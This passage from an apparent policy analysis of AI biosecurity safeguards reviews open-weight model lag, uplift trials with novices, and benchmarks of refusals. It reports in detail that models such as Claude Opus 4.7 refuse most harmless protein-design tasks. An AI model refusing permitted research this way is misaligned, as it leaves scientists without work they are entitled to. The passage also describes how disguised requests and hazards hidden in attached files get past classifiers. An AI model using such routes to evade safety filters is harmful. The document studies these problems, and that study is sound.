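The government also has less influence over AI companies through research funding than it has over DNA suppliers. Federally funded scientists make up a very large share of American DNA customers, so a rule about their purchases can change how a supplier treats all its customers. Scientists are a small fraction of a chatbot's users, and Anthropic and OpenAI already sell different versions to different customers. If the government required grant-holders to use only well-guarded models, a developer could comply with one product and leave the others unchanged.

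### Open-weight models

The norm of early safeguards matters most for open-weight models, where it is also weakest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused the smallest share of risky questions in the BioTIER tests. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers publish more of their models than American developers do, which makes model-level safeguards harder to enforce.

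Even an open-weight developer that wants to follow the norm has fewer means of doing so. Reflection AI trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can retrain it to comply. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others could put a classifier in front of it, as Anthropic does with Claude, but the freely available classifiers are poor at biology. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, a biology software company, tested six of them on 33 disguised dangerous tasks and 40 legitimate ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most dangerous tasks, 76%, but also flagged 55% of the legitimate ones. Another classifier caught 9% of the dangerous tasks. The classifiers tended to react to the names of diseases, and five of the six blocked a project on controlling malaria. The test was small, and most of the classifiers were not built for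 biology, but it does show that developers who rely on free tools do not yet benefit from Anthropic's progress.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately would leave out the classifier. The only safeguards that might still work are those that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, such as filtering the training data. Removing knowledge after training is less promising, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to reverse it with modest effort. Running classifiers and vetting scientists teaches a company very little about either method, so closed developers are mostly practising skills that open-weight developers can't use.

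In the earlier example, starting safeguards a year early had an even chance of avoiding six months in which a dangerous model was available without protection, and it was worthwhile if the expected harm was above 4 units per month. Suppose an open-weight model with the same abilities appears four months after the closed one. During the last two months, an attacker blocked by the closed model can use the open one, so the early start avoids only four months of exposure. By the same inequality, the expected monthly harm then has to be above 12 / (0.5 × 4) = 6 units for the early start to be worthwhile. If the open-weight model appears after one month, the expected monthly harm has to be above 24 units.

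Good safeguards on the leading closed models would mainly delay attackers, who would get each new ability about four months later, when an open-weight model catches up. That is little time for slow defences. It would cover only about a third of the 340-day phase-in of the American screening policy. The delay would help a government more if it had already begun preparing, or a vaccine team if it could use the stronger closed model in the meantime.

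The lag may also be longer in practice than the average suggests. Four months is a general estimate, and the gap might be larger or smaller in the parts of biology that matter to an attacker. Beam has about 500 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so a person who wants to run it privately has to rent or buy powerful hardware and know how to use it. Anthropic's first classifiers targeted people with only a basic technical background, many of whom would probably start with a popular chatbot. A company that guards that chatbot can still stop some of them, and its investigators may notice others. Well-resourced attackers would lose little by switching to an open-weight model.

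An attacker who gets all the advice he needs from an open-weight model still has to obtain biological material, so the DNA rules matter more as open models catch up, even though they don't block other routes to a pathogen. ChinaTalk proposes adding DNA screening to the agenda of the planned US-China talks, because neither government would have to give up much or verify the other's promises about its AI models.

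## How the forecasts of biological uplift have held up

Early filters, review teams and DNA laws are justified only if AI models come to give attackers serious help before the defences would otherwise have been ready, a premise that critics call speculation. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly forecast such help since early 2025, and outside researchers have since tested some of the same models with people who had almost no laboratory experience, so the forecasts can now be compared with test results.

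### What the developers predicted and later concluded

The table lists the main statements in order. Each is a company's own judgement of its own model.

| Date | Model | The company's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Well below the threshold for helping novices, but later models would soon approach or cross it |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold |
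| June 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Below High, but upcoming models would reach it |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | High, again without conclusive evidence |
| June to August 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Could give a malicious actor significant uplift, but had not crossed CB-2 |
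| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | At CB-1, below CB-2 |

ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software for its user, was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI released it about a month after forecasting that upcoming models would reach that level. The company also treated GPT-5 as High, and later the GPT-5.6 family, according to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia elmondja, hogyan kell biológiai fegyvert csinálni?* (2026).

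Both companies forecast the timing well. Anthropic said "soon", and three months later it had a model for which it could not rule out the danger. But each company also judged whether its own forecast had come true, and in 2025 neither claimed that it had, only that it could not rule out the danger. Part of the reason may be that the tests had become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) analysed which test tasks still reveal differences in what models can do. Many no longer do, but models' recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk.

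The companies also had little direct evidence from trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, listed only one such trial, by Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 2.1 times as high as the control group, and people with Opus 4 about 2.5 times as high. In groups that small, one or two unusually good planners could account for the difference between the models, and the trial did not test whether anyone could carry out a plan.

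Anthropic's statements in 2026 are more definite. In August it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else, and that the model now outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A few months earlier, after several scientists reported alarming answers from chatbots, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm (SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026)). Fable 5 came out after that exchange, so Anthropic may have been describing a stronger model. Companies may also describe the danger differently when they are defending a chatbot than when they are defending a filter.

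Claiming that a model provides significant uplift is consistent with denying that it has crossed CB-2. CB-2 roughly requires that a model be able to replace a skilled team's best scientists, and a model can save such a team months of work without being able to do that. But together, the two claims leave a wide range of capabilities that Anthropic considers dangerous enough to justify blocking most biology but not dangerous enough to reach the next threshold. The stricter wording of CB-2 that Anthropic adopted in 2026 probably widens this range.

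Anthropic's August post supports its newer worry about well-resourced attackers by citing an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. The evidence for uplift to skilled teams is mostly Anthropic's own. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, highlighted some of it from the July tests of Claude Opus 5. The model beat the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists on novel design problems, and for 7 of 10 target pathogens it designed workable DNA constructs that got past at least one screening method. These results are strong, but they cover only design, the stage before anyone tries to grow anything.

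### A laboratory trial with beginners

Outsiders have tested the 2025 forecast about novices more thoroughly. By then, models had begun to beat specialists on written tests. Someone who worked on the main trial recalls in an article for METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether this would help a beginner do laboratory work.

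*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025, with goals but no protocols and nobody to ask for help. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

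The tasks imitated reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and used a virus common in gene therapy. Participants first had to measure tiny volumes accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, to assemble two rings of DNA from a stock of fragments, and to get cells to produce the virus. Another task was to measure RNA. Scorers did not know which group had produced the samples.

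Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. At the rates they saw, they calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds from five successes in 76 people would raise the success rate from about 7% to about 12%, or nine or ten people out of 77.

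In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability that access helped at all was 85.5%.

People with models also kept cells alive more often (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance) and did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people with models found them less useful in week 8 than in week 2.

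These results bear directly on the companies' precautions in 2025, because participants could use o3 and Claude Opus 4, and from 7 August also GPT-5. Critics can fairly say that, at the time, an unfiltered model gave a typical beginner little practical help beyond what the internet offered. The added risk from beginners was therefore probably small, and filters on those models probably prevented little harm from them. At its upper end, the interval includes an effect that many people would call significant, but not one several times larger.

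The trial may understate what a determined attacker could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than real life in one important way, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

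### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Beginners might have failed because nobody can learn manual skill from text, or because the models gave them bad advice. The reason matters for forecasts because better models can give better advice but may not be able to make up for a lack of manual skill.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to separate the two. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, focused on the DNA assembly task. It starts with a puzzle that needs no manual skill, in which participants had to pick the right pieces from a bank of 17 and the right method for joining them.

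In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct DNA, so manual work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the correct fragments in their last attempt, and four of these chose the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the manual work was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

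The 41% rate is probably too high for the whole group, because the people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful workers. If it applied to all 60, about 25 would have made the correct DNA instead of 12. Correct advice might therefore have roughly doubled success at this task, but those people would still have had to produce the virus.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is the most direct evidence that the trial's result is already out of date. But it concerns only the quality of the models' advice, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which beginners used the newer models.

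### Beginners at the computer

The effect is much larger on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, gave novices problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. (Those rounded scores give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.) This is a good objection to the headline figure, but the improvement is still the kind of gain that the laboratory trial was meant to detect and did not.

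Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with models scored 28%, and recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices were evidently asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. Uplift could therefore rise even if models stopped improving, because people learn to use them or the software around them gets easier to use. Models that run experiments themselves in cloud laboratories, as Nevo of RAND has described, would depend even less on the user's skill.

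In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Since they were novices, this suggests that much of what companies learned from early safeguards was how easily people got round them.

### The biologists' case against the forecasts

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that an attacker could not count on getting a virus just by putting its genetic material into cells. Experiments with viruses often fail, and people learn to diagnose and fix the failures mostly through practice. Biologists call such know-how tacit knowledge because it is hard to write down. If lacking it is the main obstacle, a model that can recite every published protocol would give an attacker little help.

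Steph Guerra, who led RAND's biosecurity strategy and trained as a molecular biologist, agrees that information is only "one small step". In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says an attacker would still have to obtain the materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She also concedes that it is hard to test how much a model adds to the whole sequence. A critic could reasonably say that developers are forecasting a quantity they do not know how to measure.

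Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (June 2026), written by an anonymous biologist, is harsher. It accuses Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological risk with poor public evidence that its models are competent in biology. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic's most alarming claims rest on its own assessments, which outsiders cannot repeat on an unfiltered model.

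Critics can also point out that people have tended to overestimate how much AI helps beginners. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Later that year the laboratory trial found that models did not significantly help beginners with much simpler work. The trial's designers had expected a model to double the success rate. When the models gave advice, they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to co-author Joe Torres.

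Public reports of misuse don't show that a model's help was decisive either. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Origo, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI expanded its abilities in the summer of 2025. Experts reportedly judged some of the answers dangerously accurate, and OpenAI blocked the accounts. In India, police investigated a doctor and others who had allegedly consulted chatbots in a plot to make ricin, a poison, but it is unclear whether the answers helped (Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*). Both cases are evidence that some people want this kind of help.

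Together, this is strong evidence that models in 2025 did not turn beginners into weapon-makers, but weaker evidence that later models won't. For instance, the number of steps in an attack keeps the absolute risk small, but AI could still increase it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five stages and an attacker has a one in ten chance of succeeding at each. The whole attempt then succeeds once in 100,000 tries. A model that doubles the chance of success at one stage doubles the overall chance, here to one in 50,000, however hard the other four stages are.

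SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply to the argument from tacit knowledge in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They accept that expert judgement, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure, takes years to acquire. But they argue that basic techniques take only days or weeks to learn, and that the simplest routes to misuse require nothing more. They point to the thousands of high-school students who compete each year in engineering biological systems.

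The laboratory trial supports each side on a different task. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep human cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. That fits Jia and colleagues' view. However, only about one in 15 of that group completed the whole core sequence, despite having a stocked laboratory and eight weeks of daily sessions. If basic skills were enough, more of them should have finished. They may have needed more time or better advice on the DNA puzzle, but on current evidence the barrier is lower than Imperiale's argument implies and higher than the word "myth" suggests.

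Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, says that AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. The experts the Guardian consulted consider its use by well-equipped organisations the more immediate risk. These views undercut the 2025 forecast about novices and support Anthropic's later concern about states. Misuse by such organisations is also a problem for the companies' safeguards, because they are the best placed to evade them.

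### What forecasters expected

Nobody can measure the whole risk, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

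In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and well defended against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen their orders.

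These figures allow a rough guess at x, the expected harm of each month without safeguards. The difference between 1.5% and 0.4% is 1.1 percentage points a year. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would be 1,100 expected deaths a year, or about 90 a month, and a larger epidemic would raise the figure. But part of the reduction would come from DNA screening, so the share due to safeguards on AI models is smaller. The experts also did not have to show how they reached their numbers.

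There is reason to doubt the jump to 1.5%. By 2026, models were scoring about as well as teams of top virologists on the troubleshooting test, so the experts' answers implied that the higher risk already applied. But after o3 came out, the institute asked a second group about the risk in 2028, and their median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the groups were different and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the second group could take o3's abilities into account, and apparently did not think they changed the risk much.

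The second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but the virologists, despite their expertise, clearly overestimated how many beginners would complete the tasks.

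After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of participants using AI models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They therefore expect beginners to improve slowly, which puts them closer to the critics than to the companies. Parry and colleagues caution that models' scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

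People in national security are more alarmed. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 70% of more than 100 such experts thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The figure combines the two views, so it is hard to tell how many experts held each. It also measures how widespread the worry is, not whether it is correct.

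### A result that would count against the forecasts

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI said they could not rule out a present danger from Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, and that later models would give serious help. The laboratory trial counts against the first claim for beginners, because it covered models of the same generation. It can't refute the second, because a single trial of mid-2025 models provides a baseline but no trend, and a forecaster who expected uplift to arrive with the models of 2027 would also have expected little of it in 2025.

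The trial should still change people's views somewhat. If beginners had done far better with the models of 2025, everyone would have taken that as strong support for the forecasts, so the absence of such a result should count slightly against them. The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% in Parry and colleagues' second survey seems a reasonable adjustment.

Repeating the trial would be much more informative. If beginners with the best 2026 models still finished no more often than beginners with the internet, even though those models had stopped making the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, bad advice would no longer be a good explanation for the first result. A third failure, with the models of 2027, would make it hard to argue that written tests predict anything about beginners in a laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to consider the opposite result, in which 25% of the model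 group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. The median estimate of outbreak risk more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. With 77 people in each group, that would be about 19 successes against 4, a difference that even a trial of the original size would almost certainly detect.

A convincing negative result would need a much bigger trial. Take a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from success rate p₁ to p₂, and who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in that direction. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

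n ≈ 6.2 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a doubling from 5% to 10%, this comes to 6.2 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 340 people in each group and 680 in all, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. A trial could use fewer people if it gave participants more time or easier core tasks, so that more of them finished. For a comparison between 30% and 60%, about 31 people in each group would be enough.

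Any such trial would also lag behind the models. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by then each company had released newer models. The forecasts would be easier to check if they came with dates, since "soon" and "upcoming models" set no deadline. A company could state, for instance, that by the end of 2027 a beginner with its best model will complete the core tasks twice as often as one without it. Neither company was that specific in its public statements in 2025.

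None of this would test Anthropic's current claim about skilled attackers. That would take a trial comparing experts who use models with equally good experts who don't. In Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated how long the work would have taken without the model, which is weaker evidence than having a second team do the work without it. Running such a control group for the weeks that the graders estimated would be expensive but possible.

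## What the safeguards cost researchers

The earlier examples of when an early start is worthwhile assumed that safeguards place a burden of one unit a month on the company and its users, which is a made-up figure. The real figure matters as much as the forecasts do. Much of the burden falls on scientists whose requests a filter blocks. Nobody has estimated its monthly size, but in 2026 two teams measured how often models refuse legitimate biology requests, and others recorded how much worse a model does on scientific tasks with its filters on.

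### The same task with different proteins

Researchers increasingly use language models to run protein design projects, in which the model chooses and operates the specialist software. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested which models would do such work, using 47 design tasks in three versions each, or 141 prompts. The versions of each task have nearly the same wording but name different target proteins. One task, for instance, asks for a new protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the harmless version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates in the dual-use version. If a model answers one version and refuses another, the target is probably the reason.

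The team gave each prompt five times to 19 models in May 2026. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On harmless human proteins alone, Kimi refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third of the time, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or less.

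To compare how well models tell the risk levels apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = (share of risky requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

If a model refuses 90 of 100 risky requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones, its J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of request.

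| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, dual-use target | J | Refused, openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
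| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

Opus 4.7 told the risk levels apart much less well than its predecessors. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused everything they had refused and 23 more prompts, 21 of which had harmless targets. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression and not a safety improvement. The added refusals clearly burden researchers, but the test could not have detected much of a safety improvement because the older versions already refused every dual-use prompt. The test also contained no disguised requests, so it would not show the benefit if Anthropic had tightened the filter to stop people who disguise theirs.

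The score also depends on what counts as risky. J counts refusing a dual-use prompt as a success, even though these prompts describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might become a treatment for poisoning. The last column of the table comes from 15 separate prompts that openly ask for help causing harm. If these replace the dual-use prompts in the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, while Opus 4.7's stays at 0.23. So how people judge Gemini will depend on whether they think unverified users should get dual-use help, but Opus 4.7 does badly either way.

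Opus 4.7 looks much less restrictive on BioTIER, the SecureBio test described earlier, where it refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts. Those prompts are mostly shorter and more conceptual, whereas RefusalBench prompts request working designs, so refusals probably affect professional scientists more than students. Refusal rates also vary greatly with the type of work. The four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. The two tests' results differ even more for Kimi K2.6, which refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's risky prompts, according to Marshall and colleagues. Either the kind of question or the service hosting the model makes an enormous difference. A laboratory therefore can't rely on one published refusal rate when it chooses a model.

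Scientists can't easily get past the filters by stating their credentials, either. Weidener and colleagues reran 36 of the prompts with different standing instructions to the model, one of which described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. With that description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of the harmless prompts, up from 42%. This result comes from only 12 prompts, but it suggests that an unsupported claim of credentials is no substitute for the vetted access that companies have begun to offer.

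### Hazards hidden in the data

Many scientists now give models whole projects, with data files attached, and let them work as agents that run software and take many steps without supervision. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) tested how filters handle that kind of work. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. In one routine task, the user requests small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a request that resembles work on antivenoms. In one hazardous task, the user requests a way to produce and purify a protein described in an attached file. The protein is a toxin, but the request does not mention this, and the agent has to analyse the sequence to find out.

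A request's topic is a poor guide to its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked requests containing the words "venom" or "toxin" would have obstructed that research.

The team tested 16 configurations, each a model combined with software that gives it tools, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models had the highest rates on both. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which makes J negative. J would be −0.12 for a configuration that refused 62% of the hazardous tasks and 74% of the routine ones.

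Refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks rose and fell together across configurations, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond more to a request's wording than to its biology. The correlation alone doesn't prove this. If three models refused 5%, 10% and 15% of routine tasks and 30%, 60% and 90% of hazardous ones, the correlation would be perfect even though every model distinguished well between the two. The better evidence is that configurations usually refused a larger share of routine tasks than of hazardous ones.

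The test's design partly explains even that result. The specialists kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while the routine tasks contained many of them, so a filter that reads only the request was bound to do badly. The test shows that a careful person could get a hazard past such a filter by putting it in a file, but not that filters miss most people who seek dangerous help, since many of them may ask for it openly.

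Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues hope that models will screen requests better if they can examine the biology first, and they tested this by asking agents to judge whether each task was safe. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks this way, compared with 13% when they were only asked to do the work. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks on its own judgement, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model to look for danger may mostly make it refuse more tasks, whether or not they are hazardous. The evidence is limited because the filters blocked so many runs that few reached the point where the model judged the task.

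Both teams have a commercial interest in fewer refusals. Wintermute's co-authors come from LatchBio, a biology software company, and American Wetware in Boston. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". RefusalBench's five authors all work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their paper is about choosing models to run research automatically. Their code is public, as are all but the openly harmful prompts, so others can rerun most of the test. LatchBio has released only two example tasks and restricts access to the rest for safety. SecureBio has no obvious reason to want looser filters, and its BioTIER results agree with the two teams' findings for the strictest Claude models, though not for most others.

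Neither test can show how the safeguards affect real attackers. Both used requests that researchers had invented, included no jailbreak attempts, and stopped at the first outcome. An attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, split it up or change models. The tests also did not measure whether an answer would have brought anyone closer to a weapon. They are better evidence of how much the safeguards hinder scientists than of how well they stop attackers, because the routine tasks resemble what scientists ask for and nobody knows what a typical attacker asks.

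### The price of stopping one harmful request

Youden's J doesn't depend on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives one million biology requests, 10 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. J is 0.94, higher than for any model in the table above. But the filter blocks about 10,000 harmless requests from scientists, students and patients while stopping 9 or 10 harmful ones, a ratio of roughly 1,050 to 1.

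The filter can still be worth its cost. If each mistaken block takes up 15 minutes of a researcher's time, at $60 an hour, the 10,000 blocks cost $150,000, or about $15,800 for each harmful request stopped. If a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, the filter is worth its cost when stopping one harmful request reduces the chance of such an attack by more than about 1 in 630,000. If each mistaken block takes up a full working day, the reduction has to be more than about 1 in 20,000.

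Someone who believes that a model gives attackers serious help would probably accept either figure, while someone who thinks that most harmful requests come from the curious or the incompetent might reject both. The judgment also depends on what other help attackers can get. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts. If only one in 100 of the people the filter stops cannot get equally good help elsewhere, the filter has to prevent 100 times as much harm in that one case to justify the same burden on researchers. With 15-minute blocks, the required reduction in risk for that person is about 1 in 6,300. A filter on the best model can still be useful when other models are available, because a worse model may give worse advice, but it has to prevent more harm in each case where it makes a difference.

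A company can usually adjust this filter's cut-off as well as choose whether to use it. Suppose that a looser setting wrongly flags 0.15% of harmless requests and catches 85% of the harmful ones. It blocks about 1,500 harmless requests and stops 8 or 9 harmful ones. The stricter setting therefore blocks 8,500 more harmless requests to stop one more harmful request. At $15 a block, stopping that one request costs $127,500, about eight times the average cost per harmful request stopped. Because the average can look reasonable even when the last increase in strictness isn't worth its cost, anyone defending a strict setting has to justify that increase.

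Anthropic deliberately adds a safety margin that blocks some very likely benign requests, because missing a harmful one could be much worse. This reasoning is sound in principle, but to know whether the margin is too wide, the company would need real values for the invented numbers in this example. It can estimate the number of mistaken blocks from its own traffic, but it can only guess how many attackers there are and how much harm each would do.

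### Blocks in the middle of a task

A refusal disrupts research more when it comes partway through a multi-step task than when it follows a single question. A student who asks one question and is refused can look the answer up. An agent designing a protein might predict a structure, generate candidates, choose sequences and simulate each one, and each step needs the results of the previous one. If the model refuses one step, the later steps lack their input and the run stops.

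Small refusal rates add up over long tasks. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a mistaken block, about two-thirds of 20-step tasks will finish, but only a little over a third of 50-step tasks. The blocks are unlikely to be independent, though, because filters respond to a project's subject matter. Some projects will run without trouble, while others, such as the doctoral student's work on her virus, will stop on every attempt. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of agents using protein design software, in which three of six models refused every task.

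A fallback can keep the agent running on a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that when Fable 5 came out, the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic only in Anthropic's own applications. Developers who connected their software to the model directly got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so a user who didn't check the log could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable's.

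Benchmark scores indicate that the safeguards have little effect on most users but greatly hinder scientists who have no fallback. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. Fable's overall score on the company's index of business tasks barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

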